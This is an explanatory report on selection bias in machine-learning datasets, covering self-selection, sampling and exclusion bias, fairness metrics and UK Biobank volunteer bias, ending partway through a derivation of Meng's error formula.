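# Selection bias in machine-learning datasets: self-selection, sampling bias and exclusion, and their effects on fairness

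## What is selection bias in a training dataset?

Selection bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the population it is used to draw conclusions about. It arises when some members of that population are more likely than others to enter the data and nobody accounts for the difference. The problem is more pressing in machine learning because models make predictions about people outside their training data, often to help decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed. Claims that such a model treats groups fairly usually rest on data from the same source, so selection bias can distort those claims as well as the predictions.

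### How a model learns from examples

A training dataset is a collection of past cases whose results somebody has recorded. For a lender, each case is one applicant. The applicant's features, written X, are the facts available at the time of the decision, such as income and existing debts. The outcome label, Y, is what the lender would like to know and finds out only later. Here Y=1 means that the applicant repaid and Y=0 that the applicant defaulted. (Some credit papers use the opposite coding, which swaps the meaning of "positive" and "negative".)

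Training is a search through a large family of possible rules for turning X into a guess about Y. The learning algorithm compares the guesses with the recorded outcomes, gives each mistake a penalty called the loss, and adjusts the rule until the average loss is low. Most of these rules first produce a score. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, shows that the ideal score is the frequency of positive outcomes among people with the same features, P(Y=1 | X=x). No real dataset has enough people for every combination of features, so the algorithm has to estimate some of these frequencies from similar cases. The lender then picks a threshold and approves everyone who scores above it.

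The target population is the people the lender will use the model on, and any claim that the model is fair is a claim about them. A protected group is a part of that population whose members share a characteristic, such as race, sex or religion, that has historically been a basis for discrimination. The variable A records membership in a protected group.

### The selection indicator

S=1 denotes a member of the target population who ends up in the dataset, and S=0 denotes one who does not. The selection probability P(S=1 | X, Y) is the chance that someone with features X and outcome Y is included, and it can vary from person to person. The data follow the distribution P(X, Y | S=1), but the lender needs P(X, Y), the distribution for the whole target population.

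Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants, of whom 80,000 would repay a loan and 20,000 would default. It approves 60,000, of whom 54,000 will repay and 6,000 will default. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lender can observe repayment only among the clients it accepted. The lender may keep the rejected applicants' forms, but without outcomes they cannot serve as ordinary training examples, so S=1 in effect means "accepted".

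The selection probability was 54,000/80,000 = 0.675 for people who would repay and 6,000/20,000 = 0.3 for people who would default. Overall it was 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives the repayment rate in the dataset:

P(Y=1 | S=1) = P(S=1 | Y=1) × P(Y=1) / P(S=1) = 0.675 × 0.8 / 0.6 = 0.9

Among all applicants the rate is 0.8. Every record in the file is accurate, and the file still gives the wrong answer about applicants.

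Could the lender work its way back to the right one? *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, writes the population's outcome rate as a weighted average of the rates among the selected and the unselected. Without the features, the lender's version is

P(Y=1) = P(S=1) × P(Y=1 | S=1) + P(S=0) × P(Y=1 | S=0)

The lender knows that 60% of applicants got a loan and that 90% of those repaid, but not how many of the rejected applicants would have repaid. The repayment rate across all applicants could therefore be anywhere from 54%, if every rejected applicant would have defaulted, to 94%, if every one would have repaid. In this example, the true rate among the rejected is 65%, but the lender doesn't know that. To narrow the range, it has to make an assumption about the applicants it rejected or collect data on whether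 they would repay.

Selection does not always create bias. The encyclopedia entry *Selection Bias* gives the example of women who each toss a coin to decide whether to take a job. A researcher who studies only the employed women then has a smaller but representative sample. If instead only highly educated women work, the sample misrepresents women in general. Even unequal selection probabilities can be corrected for when they are known. For example, a survey team may deliberately interview extra people from a small region and then give each of them less weight.

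Whether a dataset is biased also depends on the target population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, use the example of records from a single hospital, where S indicates whether a person in the United States went to that hospital. The records may be fine for a model meant for that hospital's own patients, but they are a heavily selected sample for a national model. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the country then used it, and critics later faulted it for generalising poorly.

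In the loan case, the lender did the selecting. In other cases, people select themselves, or a collector finds some of them more easily than others. The effect on a model depends a good deal on whether selection was related to the outcome, as it was with the loans.

### From surveys to machine learning

Survey statisticians know selection bias well. Teaching material from the University of Auckland advises treating opt-in polls by television shows and websites as entertainment, because people with very strong opinions are far more likely to take part.

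The classic treatment in econometrics is James Heckman's *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (1979), which showed that an analyst can treat a non-random sample as a regression with a missing variable. The working-paper version (Heckman, 1977) used women's wages as the main example. A researcher sees a market wage only for women who have taken paid work, and they took it partly because of what they could earn. Suppose the wage equation is Y = Xβ + U, where U stands for everything unmeasured. U averages zero in the whole population, but it may not among women with jobs, where its average can shift with whatever influences the decision to work. Having children, for example, affects whether a woman works, so it can appear to affect her wage even if it has no such effect. Heckman's remedy was to estimate each person's probability of selection, use it to compute the expected value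 of the missing term, and add that value to the regression.

According to the same working paper, competent analysts already knew about selection bias, but their accepted practice was to ignore it in the estimates and mention it in the text. In Heckman's own results, for women aged 30 to 44 in a 1967 national survey, selection mattered for estimates of how much women worked, but there was little sign of it in estimates of their hourly wage.

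Machine-learning researchers took up selection bias late. *Binary Classification under Sample Selection Bias* (2008) still described the discussion in the field as very recent, and suggested that one reason was that the problem can be dismissed as a bad choice of training set. Zadrozny introduced the problem to the field in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (2004). Heckman's procedure works only for linear regression, and econometricians mostly want the true coefficients, whereas Zadrozny wanted accurate predictions from any kind of classifier. In the paper, each example has a selection variable s, and the learner receives only the examples with s=1. The learner therefore minimises its expected loss over selected people, although its users care about the loss over everyone.

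### Sampling error, label bias and an unequal society

Even a random sample differs a little from its population. This difference is called sampling error, and it shrinks as the sample grows. If the lender could draw applicants at random and learn their outcomes, a sample of 100 would typically miss the true repayment rate of 80% by about 4 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about 0.4. More data does not correct selection bias. If the lender samples only its accepted clients, 90% of whom repay, a larger sample brings the estimate closer to 90% and makes the lender more confident in a figure that is 10 points too high for applicants as a whole.

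Zadrozny found something similar in an experiment on Adult, a public dataset for predicting income, where people under 30 were nine times as likely as older people to enter the training sample. The error rate of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as unrelated once the outcome is known, rose as this biased sample grew. Logistic regression, which models the probability of the outcome directly, did worse when trained on the biased sample than on an unbiased one of the same size, but the gap shrank with more data. Some kinds of selection are evidently harmless to some learners, given enough examples.

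With label bias, the right people are in the data but their recorded outcomes are systematically wrong. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, contrast a case of label bias with a possible case of selection bias. A widely used American healthcare algorithm used health costs as a proxy for health needs. Because the health system had historically spent less on Black patients with the same needs, the labels made those patients look healthier than they were. Adding more patients would not have corrected the labels. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, using data that relied heavily on tips from citizens. If people were more likely to report a foreigner than a Dutch national for the same offence, the data would have included the foreign offenders but missed many Dutch ones, which is selection bias.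 Favier and colleagues present this as plausible but do not claim to have established it.

Formally, label bias flips some values of the label Y without changing the distribution of features and groups, while selection bias keeps or drops whole records. An investigator therefore has to look for better measurements of the same people when the problem is label bias, and for the missing people when it is selection bias.

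Some datasets accurately describe an unequal society. Suppose one group has lower savings because employers have long discriminated against it, and its members default more often as a result. A complete and accurate file of all loan applicants will show a lower repayment rate for that group. The file contains no selection bias, but a model trained on it may still pass the disadvantage on. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) follows Friedman and Nissenbaum in separating the statistician's neutral use of "bias" from the moral sense of unfair discrimination. In Stinson's example, Toronto school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Stinson notes that the dataset could have been fixed only by changing people's surnames, because the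 list of names was already complete and correct.

Imagining a census, in which everyone is selected (S=1), helps distinguish selection bias from other problems in a dataset. A census would eliminate selection bias and sampling error, but not label bias or historical inequality.

### Measuring fairness

The same distinction runs through the measurement of fairness. Imagine that a lender, as an experiment, lends to all 360 of its applicants and merely notes what its model would have decided. The model gives each applicant a score R of 0.75 or 0.25, meant as the probability of repayment, and would approve those with 0.75. The experiment yields these counts:

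| Group | Score and decision | Repaid | Defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, approve | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| A | 0.25, refuse | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| B | 0.75, approve | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 0.25, refuse | 30 | 90 | 120 |

The base rate is the share of a group with the positive outcome, P(Y=1 | A=a). It is 100/200 = 50% in group A and 60/160 = 37.5% in group B.

Demographic parity compares approval rates without regard to outcomes. It requires P(Ŷ=1 | A=a), the probability of a positive prediction (here, an approval), to be the same in every group. The model approves 50% of group A and 25% of group B, so the demographic parity difference is 25 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected to this measure on two grounds. A lender could satisfy it by approving good applicants in one group and carelessly chosen applicants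 in the other, as long as the percentages match. The measure can also rule out a model that makes no mistakes. Here, a perfect predictor would fail because it would approve 50% of group A and 37.5% of group B.

Hardt and colleagues instead proposed equal opportunity, under which people who will repay should have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. This means the true positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a), must be equal across groups. It is 75/100 = 75% in group A and 30/60 = 50% in group B, an equal opportunity difference of 25 percentage points. Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=a), the rate at which the model approves people who go on to default. These are 25/100 = 25% in group A and 10/100 = 10% in group B, so the model does not meet this requirement either.

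A score is calibrated if, within each group, a fraction r of the people with score r have the positive outcome: P(Y=1 | R=r, A=a) = r. The model is perfectly calibrated. Of those who scored 0.75, 75 out of 100 repaid in group A and 30 out of 40 in group B, and the lower score is just as accurate in both groups. The model's error rates still differ between the groups. *Classification* proves that when base rates differ, an imperfect two-valued score like this one cannot both be calibrated within each group and satisfy equalized odds. A gap in true positive rates alone is therefore not evidence of bad data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make the same point about medicine in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even the best possible medical model will often perform unequally across groups whose health really differs.

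All of these quantities describe the target population, but an analyst has to compute them from the people in the data. Suppose the lender had skipped the experiment and followed its model. The two "refuse" rows would have no outcomes and would drop out of the table. Both groups would show a base rate of 75%. Everyone left would be an approved applicant, so the approval rate and the true positive rate would both be 100% in each group. The two 25-point gaps would vanish from the analysis, even though half of group B's good payers would still go without a loan. Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparisons between groups may be invalid under selection bias unless the analyst states assumptions about how the selection worked.

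## What are the standard categories, and why do published lists disagree?

Researchers have named most of the ways people go missing from data, and several surveys and standards list these names. The lists use the same terms but define them differently. In some, self-selection is a kind of sampling bias. In others, the two are separate problems, or sampling bias is a result of selection bias. In *Representation Bias in Data*, a survey of methods for finding and repairing gaps in datasets, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) concede that there is no consensus on what causes the gaps.

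### Selection bias and sampling bias

The simplest arrangement is a family tree. The standards bodies ISO/IEC (2021) use one in TR 24027, their technical report on bias in AI systems. At the top is selection bias, which occurs when the choice of samples gives a dataset a different make-up from the real world. It has three branches:

- Sampling bias occurs when the collector does not draw records randomly from the intended population.
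- Coverage bias occurs when the population in the data is not the one the model makes predictions about. An example is a model of who will enjoy dramas, built from a survey of people who watch comedies.
- Non-response bias occurs when some groups opt out of surveys at different rates from others.

Google's course material on machine learning uses the same hierarchy of categories, with almost the same wording at the top level. The ISO/IEC text is still in use. Singapore adopted it unchanged in 2026, according to the Singapore Standards eShop listing for *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026).

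*Generic risks and biases*, guidance for parliaments from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), also classes sampling bias as a form of selection bias, but it lists coverage bias and participation bias (another name for non-response) as forms of sampling bias. Someone who refuses to answer a survey therefore contributes to sampling bias under the IPU's classification, but to a separate form of selection bias under Google's.

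Other authors merge selection bias and sampling bias. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) has a single entry for "sample or selection bias". *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) lists 23 types of bias and describes self-selection as a subtype of "the selection or sampling bias", as if the two were synonyms. It has no separate entry for selection bias, but it has one for sampling bias, which it defines as the result of "non-random sampling of subgroups".

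That definition of sampling bias covers only how many people come from each subgroup. Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary study of pasta and body mass index that covers inactive people, moderately active people and athletes. Within each subgroup, people who eat more pasta have a lower index, but across the whole sample they have a higher one. If the researchers then sample one subgroup more often than the others, the overall trend almost disappears, but the trends within the subgroups don't change. The definition leaves out the possibility that the athletes in the study are unlike other athletes.

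Shahbazi and colleagues treat selection bias and sampling bias as cause and effect. In their example, a researcher mails a survey to people in Chicago. If the researcher picks only addresses near downtown, that is selection bias, a failure to choose people at random. Now suppose the addresses are random and the survey asks "Do you like responding to surveys?" Only 10% of the recipients reply, and 99% of those say that they love it. This is self-selection bias, because people who usually throw surveys away did not reply. If all the non-respondents would have answered no, the true share of people who love surveys is 9.9%. On this account, sampling bias is present whenever the collected sample is not random over Chicago's population, whatever the cause.

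Even so, Shahbazi and colleagues use "selection bias" inconsistently. In their introduction, the term also covers changes in the population after the collector gathered the data, which have nothing to do with how anyone picked addresses.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups twelve biases under the heading "selection and sampling". They include exclusion bias, measurement bias and Simpson's paradox (a trend that reverses when an analyst combines subgroups). The glossary defines all twelve, but not "selection" or "sampling". It also defines activity bias (over-reliance on a platform's most active users) as a type of selection bias, but the chart places it in a different group, "use and interpretation".

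Some medical researchers distinguish sampling bias from selection bias by the kind of error each causes. Sampling bias harms external validity, which is whether a finding carries over to other people, while selection bias harms internal validity, which is whether the finding is right for the people studied. Suppose a trial randomly assigns volunteers to one of two drugs. If the volunteers are younger than most patients, the trial has sampling bias, because the comparison may be right for them but mislead doctors about older patients. If people who suffer side effects then drop out of one arm, the trial has selection bias, because the comparison is wrong even for the volunteers. In this usage, sampling bias arises roughly before the end of recruitment and selection bias after it.

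Not all medical researchers accept this distinction, and it doesn't suit machine learning very well. A trial can sometimes establish which drug works better even with unrepresentative volunteers, but a lender's model has to predict outcomes for new applicants, so external validity nearly always matters.

### Refusal and exclusion

The term "non-response" applies only when someone was asked for data, but much of the data in machine learning comes from people who offered it unasked, such as customers who review what they bought. *The Pursuit of Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) illustrates self-selection bias with a recommendation system that learns from a shopping site's reviews and so may miss the preferences of customers who never write any. Google gives a very similar example, in which readers mostly review the books they loved or hated, but classifies it as reporting bias,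 which it lists separately from selection bias.

The term "exclusion bias" is more confusing because authors disagree about what is missing. Schwartz and colleagues use it when testing and later analyses leave out specific groups of users. Medical lists also use it for missing people, such as recent migrants who are not yet in the register researchers use to find residents. But some practical guides for data scientists use it to mean deleting information that seemed unimportant, such as a whole column of a table.

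Omitting a variable is a different problem from selecting a biased sample. If a lender deletes the column for "years in current job", every applicant is still in the file and nobody's selection probability has changed. The model may get worse, but because it lacks a variable. The IPU nevertheless groups missing variables with selection bias. Its example is a used-car pricing model whose developers forgot to include the car's age. It calls this omitted-variable bias and describes it as a form of sampling bias.

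ISO/IEC have no entry for exclusion bias and place the relevant cases under other headings. They put the removal of outliers under data processing. Incomplete records have their own clause, which gives the example of patients whose medical histories have gaps because their care was fragmented. They discuss a third case under data labels, in which a system that recommends prisoners for parole has no information on whether the prisoners who were not released would have reoffended. A lender has the same problem when it never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. An earlier decision determined whose outcome anyone could observe, so it makes sense to count the parole case as selection bias.

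Survivorship bias has a similar problem. Schwartz and colleagues put it under "processing/validation" and define it as people's tendency to focus on whatever made it past a selection process. That definition describes a habit of the analyst, but a dataset may contain only survivors even when the analyst knows this.

### Why the lists differ

Published lists disagree partly because they were written for different uses. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) was meant to point engineers to the right remedy. In its example, an engineer finds that her smile detector misses too many women's smiles, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. A colleague whose model rates female job candidates too low also collects more data on women, but nothing changes. His problem is label bias, because his labels are human ratings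 of the candidates rather than their actual qualifications.

Suresh and Guttag therefore sort problems by the stage at which they arise. Their category for the data-collection stage is representation bias, which occurs when the training data contain too few examples from some part of the population for the model to learn that part well. They use "selection bias" in its traditional statistical sense, to mean that the distribution of the training data differs from the true one, or P(X, Y | S=1) ≠ P(X, Y) in the notation of the previous section. Representation bias can occur without any such difference. If a group makes up 5% of the population, it will also make up about 5% of a random sample, and the model may still be less reliable for that group.

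Shahbazi and colleagues also describe the representation rate, which compares the sizes of the groups in a dataset with one another rather than with the population. With a threshold of 0.8, a dataset of 1,000 men and women needs at least 445 of whichever sex is rarer. A random sample of the United States, which by their figures is about 7% Asian and 75% White, would fall far below that threshold. An analyst who calls a group "under-represented" may therefore mean that the dataset has fewer of its members than expected from its share of the population, fewer than a model needs, or fewer than some other group has. Only the first is evidence that selection was unequal, and from here on "under-representation" has only that meaning.

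A definition can also be too narrow for some purposes. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Yes, Your Dataset is Probably Biased* reserves "selection bias" for cases where the chance of inclusion varies across the population and is related to an attribute of interest. The group studies records of violence, and in its work on the Iraq Body Count project it found that incidents with several deaths were more likely to be recorded than others. The attribute of interest is obvious when the goal is to count deaths. But a machine-learning dataset may be used for many models, and a kind of selection that does not matter for one can matter for another.

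The lists also disagree because they borrow from one another. Mehrabi and colleagues took their entry on representation bias from Suresh and Guttag, and their entry on population bias from *Social Data* (2019), a review by Olteanu and colleagues of research on social media and similar sources. For self-selection, they cite a statistics website. Each definition made sense in its original context. Suresh and Guttag were describing how a model is built, while Olteanu and colleagues were concerned with platforms whose users differ from the people a researcher wants to study. In a single list, the entries overlap. A researcher who used posts on Pinterest, where women are over-represented, to study adults in general could classify the mistake as representation bias, population bias or sampling bias.

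Borrowing can also change what a term means. In the NIST glossary, representation bias arises from "non-random sampling of subgroups", which makes trends from one population fail to generalise to another. Mehrabi and colleagues had described sampling bias in almost the same words. Suresh and Guttag also use the term "representation bias", but NIST's definition doesn't cover their 5% group.

Finally, some names describe a cause and others an effect. "Non-response" identifies why people are missing from a dataset, while "population bias" means only that the dataset differs from the target population. Investigators often cannot recover the cause from the data alone. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that unrepresentative data can contain spurious correlations between a sensitive characteristic, such as race, and other features, and that these can closely resemble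 the correlations left by historical discrimination. To tell them apart, investigators have to find out how people got into the dataset.

### A division by who or what selects

The most useful question is therefore who or what kept a person out. There are three main possibilities, and from here on the category names have these meanings:

- Self-selection bias arises because people decide for themselves whether to take part, respond or stay.
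- Sampling bias arises from how the collector finds and draws people.
- Exclusion bias arises because a rule, a filter or an earlier decision removes people or keeps them out.

This report uses "selection bias" as the general term for self-selection, sampling bias and exclusion. This scheme is close to the ISO/IEC hierarchy, except that it treats coverage bias as part of sampling bias and makes exclusion a separate category. One practical advantage is that investigators can use the category to decide what to examine. For self-selection, they look at the people who declined to take part; for sampling bias, the collector's method; and for exclusion, the exclusion rule and the decisions behind it.

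Most of the other names in the literature fit into this division, though a few do not belong to a single category.

| Published name | Who is missing | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage bias | People whom the collector's list, location or channel does not reach | Sampling |
| Convenience sampling | People who are harder to reach than those the collector settled for | Sampling |
| Non-response or participation bias | People who got an invitation and did not take part | Self-selection |
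| Volunteer bias | People who did not come forward | Self-selection |
| Activity bias | Users of a platform who seldom post or click | Self-selection |
| Attrition | People who joined but left before anyone recorded their outcome | Self-selection if they chose to leave, exclusion if a rule removed them |
| Survivorship bias | People or firms that did not get through an earlier process | Exclusion |
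| Healthy-user bias | People in poorer health | Any of the three |

Healthy-user bias means that the people in a study are healthier than the population. It is hard to categorise because the name describes this result and not its cause. If healthy people are keener to join a health study, the cause is self-selection. If a researcher estimates the nation's health by studying only manual labourers, the cause is sampling bias, because people in poor health are less likely to have such jobs. If the study's rules bar anyone with a chronic illness, the cause is exclusion.

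When the category is unclear, it helps to find the step at which the person dropped out and ask who could have kept them in. A telephone survey provides three examples.

The survey's omission of residents who have no phone is sampling bias, because the survey team chose a method that could not reach them and could have knocked on doors instead. Although the survey misses them completely, this is not exclusion, because no rule or earlier decision turned them away. The same reasoning applies to the migrants missing from the register, even though medical lists put them under exclusion.

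Other residents answer the phone and then hang up. This is self-selection, because they could have taken part but declined. The case is less clear when someone hangs up because the interviewer doesn't speak their language. That person formally refused, but the team could have hired interviewers who spoke the language, so sampling bias is the more accurate label.

Some people answer most of the questions, but an analyst deletes their records as incomplete. Self-selection may have played a part, since they may have chosen to skip a question, but this is exclusion bias because the analyst's rule removed them from the dataset. The gaps in medical histories that worry ISO/IEC can become a selection problem in the same way. If a hospital deletes all incomplete histories, it loses the patients whose care was most fragmented.

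Some published examples change category under this test. Suresh and Guttag describe medical data that exist only for patients whose condition seemed serious enough for further screening, which they treat as a sampling method that reaches only part of the population. Under the test it counts as exclusion, because somebody's earlier judgement kept the other patients out of the data. Google's example of sampling bias is a surveyor who uses the first 200 consumers to answer an email. Much of that bias is self-selection, since enthusiastic customers are likely to answer quickly, although the surveyor contributed to it by stopping at 200.

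### Several selections in one dataset

The telephone survey went through all three kinds of selection, and real datasets often do. A person enters the final file only by passing every step, so the selection probability is a product:

P(S=1) = P(reached) × P(answers | reached) × P(kept | answered)

Suppose the survey covers two districts. In district A, the team reaches 90% of residents, 40% of those answer, and 75% of the answers remain after the team deletes incomplete records, so the selection probability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.27. In district B, the team reaches 75% of residents, 60% of those answer, and 60% of the answers are kept, which gives 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.27. The file contains 27% of each district's residents, so an analyst who compares the districts' sizes with the census will find nothing wrong, although the districts differed at every step.

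The people in the dataset from district B may still not be typical of it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also distinguishes between having too few members of a subgroup and having members whose characteristics occur in different proportions than in the real subgroup. If the team missed the poorest residents of district B and the most willing respondents were retired, the dataset would misrepresent the district even with the right number of people from it. An investigator who has found one cause should keep looking for others, because correcting the response rates alone would leave the poorest residents missing and could also upset the balance between the districts.

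Cases in the same category can also differ in whether selection depended on the outcome. If a lender phones former borrowers to ask whether they repaid, some may hang up because they are busy, and others because they defaulted and don't want to talk about it. Both are self-selection, but losing the defaulters makes repayment look more common than it is, while losing the busy borrowers probably does not. Exclusion rules differ in the same way. Deleting every record without a postcode may have nothing to do with repayment, whereas deleting every account that closed within six months could remove many borrowers who defaulted early.

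## How does self-selection change who appears in a dataset?

People invited into a dataset decide for themselves whether to take part, usually several times. They decide whether to join a study, which questions to answer, whether to let researchers see their medical records, and whether to fill in another questionnaire a year later. Each decision adds a factor to the product of probabilities used to describe the telephone survey, and the same kind of person may agree every time.

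Datasets seldom include people's reasons for declining to take part. A survey team may know a non-respondent's age and postcode, but not that she was ill, busy, bored by the subject or suspicious of the team. The missing reason matters most when it is related to the outcome, as it was for the defaulters who hung up on the lender. *Can SGD Select Good Fishermen?* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Zhou, 2025) describes a classic case that resembles Heckman's study of women's wages. Workers choose whichever of hunting, fishing and woodcutting would pay them best, so the fishermen's incomes are a poor guide to what everyone else would earn from fishing.

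### Who joined UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a database of health and genetic information on British adults. Between 2006 and 2010, its organisers invited 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who were registered with the National Health Service and lived within about 25 miles of one of 22 assessment centres. Only 503,317 (5.45%) joined. The organisers kept a few facts about nearly everyone they invited. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) used these facts to compare the people who joined with those who did not.

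Women were more likely to join than men (6.4% against 5.1%), and people over 60 were about three times as likely as people in their early forties (9% against 3%). In the least deprived areas 8.3% joined, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived areas.

The organisers knew nothing about the health of the people who stayed away, so Fry and colleagues compared participants with the Health Survey for England, a much smaller survey that draws its sample at random. These are some of the results for people aged 45 to 54:

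| | UK Biobank | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Men who smoke | 15% | 22% |
| Women who smoke | 11% | 20% |
| Men with obesity | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Women with obesity | 23.0% | 32.2% |
| Men reporting cardiovascular disease | 4.6% | 10.9% |
| Women reporting cardiovascular disease | 2.4% | 10.3% |

The two sources worded some questions differently, which may explain part of the gap in reported illness but cannot explain the gap in deaths. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among participants was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women.

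Prostate cancer was an exception, diagnosed more often among participants than in the country as a whole. Fry and colleagues suggest that health-conscious men are more likely to have the screening test, so doctors find more of their cancers. If so, the trait that made these men volunteer also affected which diagnoses appear in their records.

How representative UK Biobank appears on ethnicity depends heavily on the target population. White people made up 94.6% of participants, almost the same as the 94.5% in the 2001 census for this age range. But the assessment centres were mostly in cities. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) limited the 2011 census to people of the right ages who lived near a centre, and found that 88.8% of them were White. People from other ethnic groups therefore made up 11.2% of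 the eligible population but only 5.4% of participants.

### Distorted associations

Fry and colleagues accept that researchers cannot use UK Biobank to measure how common a disease is. They argue that researchers can still use it to study how a disease is related to its causes, and that the participants need not be representative for this purpose. That can be true. If smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by the same amount in volunteers and in everyone else, a study in which smokers are underrepresented can still measure the effect, as long as it includes enough of them for a reliable estimate.

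Self-selection can distort the relationship between two variables when both affect who joins a study. Imagine a town of 100,000 adults. Of the 60,000 with jobs, 6,000 (10%) are in poor health, and of the 40,000 without jobs, 12,000 (30%) are. A health study invites everyone. People with jobs join at a rate of 5%, whether well or ill. Healthy people without jobs, many of them retired with time to spare, join at a rate of 9%, but ill people without jobs join at a rate of only 3%. The study therefore includes 3,000 people with jobs, of whom 300 (10%) are in poor health, and 2,880 without jobs, of whom 360 (12.5%) are. Poor health is three times as common among people without jobs in the town, but a model trained on the study's data would learn hardly any association between employment and health.

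Self-selection also distorted correlations in UK Biobank, making some too weak and others too strong. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (Schoeler, Speed and colleagues, 2023) compared UK Biobank participants with 21,816 people from the Health Survey for England who met the same entry criteria. The correlation between employment status and overall health was -0.25 in the survey but only -0.06 in UK Biobank, while the correlation between household size and income was 0.20 in the survey and 0.31 in UK Biobank.

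Van Alten and colleagues used their census subsample as the benchmark because about 95% of people respond to the census. They tested 21 associations and found bias in all of them, and some had the wrong sign. In the eligible population, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. In UK Biobank they were slightly less likely to, presumably because older people in poor health had not taken part.

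Both teams then estimated each participant's probability of joining and gave more weight to the kinds of people who rarely joined. In the census comparison, this removed 87% of the bias on average from associations between yes-or-no variables. The weights came from the same variables as the associations, which made the test easier. When van Alten and colleagues rebuilt the weights without the two variables in each association, the figure fell to about 69%. Weighting also reduced the effective sample size, so the 491,268 participants in the analysis provided about as much information as 157,000 people drawn at random.

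Weights can only be based on measured traits, and van Alten and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits such as personality may also affect who joins. Barry, Gholipourshahraki and colleagues (2026) warn in *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* that if unmeasured factors are the main reason people take part, weighting will still change the estimates and may mislead researchers into thinking they have removed the bias.

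Researchers still dispute how much self-selection matters. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison of UK Biobank with 18 studies that had conventional response rates. Associations with risk factors had the same direction in both but differed in strength. In genetic analyses by Schoeler and colleagues, weighting changed the genetic correlations between pairs of traits by 0.07 on average and 0.31 at most, but only 5 of the 153 changes were statistically significant. They found no evidence that weighting reversed the effect of any genetic variant.

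Part of the disagreement comes from looking at different associations. According to van Alten and colleagues, earlier studies of volunteer bias in UK Biobank associations considered only mortality as an outcome, while their own also covered education, employment, housing and self-reported health, which are closely related to who volunteers. Volunteer bias may therefore matter less to developers predicting deaths from smoking than to those whose models rely on social circumstances. Even for mortality, though, the new weights greatly changed the estimate for one risk factor. People who did no physical activity died at 1.34 times the rate of very active people before weighting, and at 2.03 times the rate after.

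A finding about sex suggests that the decision to join causes the distortion. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* explains that sex appears to be partly heritable through the non-sex chromosomes in UK Biobank and in data from the testing company 23andMe. No known biological mechanism could cause this, and the effect does not appear in datasets that enrol people more passively. The likely explanation is that men and women volunteer for somewhat different reasons, so genetic variants related to those reasons are more common among volunteers of one sex than the other.

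### Agreeing and staying

A hospital holds records on everyone it treats, but researchers may get only the records of patients who agree to share them. Pimplaskar, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, note that most biobanks linked to health records ask patients to opt in, so participation bias should be expected.

Self-selection continues after people join a dataset. UK Biobank emails its participants optional questionnaires on subjects such as diet and mental health, and since 2014 it has invited some of them for scans of the heart, abdomen and brain. *Genetic predictors of participation in optional components of UK Biobank* found that a wide range of traits influence who takes part in these extras. The extras also seem to attract similar kinds of people to those who accepted the original invitation. Schoeler and colleagues estimated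 a genetic correlation of 0.61 between joining UK Biobank and completing its mental health survey. A model trained on the survey answers would therefore learn from people who selected themselves twice, first by joining and then by completing the survey.

UK Biobank gets its data on deaths and cancers from national registers, so participants don't have to do anything to stay in that part of the dataset. When Fry and colleagues checked, emigration had removed only 0.3% of them. A study that can follow people through existing records can largely avoid attrition, but the people it follows are still the ones who volunteered.

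Self-selection can also affect which members of a group appear in a dataset. Barry and colleagues report that UK Biobank participants with schizophrenia have milder symptoms and better outcomes than is typical. Recruiting more such volunteers would make the group larger, but a model would still be trained on few severe cases.

### Why size does not help

Half a million participants may sound like enough to outweigh these problems. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula that shows why it often isn't. Suppose a population has N people, n of them are in the dataset, and f = n/N is the fraction included. The average outcome in the dataset is the population average of S × Y divided by the population average of S, which is f. Subtracting the true average of Y leaves

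error = Cov(S, Y) / f

where Cov(S, Y) is the covariance between being in the dataset and having a high outcome. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)). The formula therefore becomes

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

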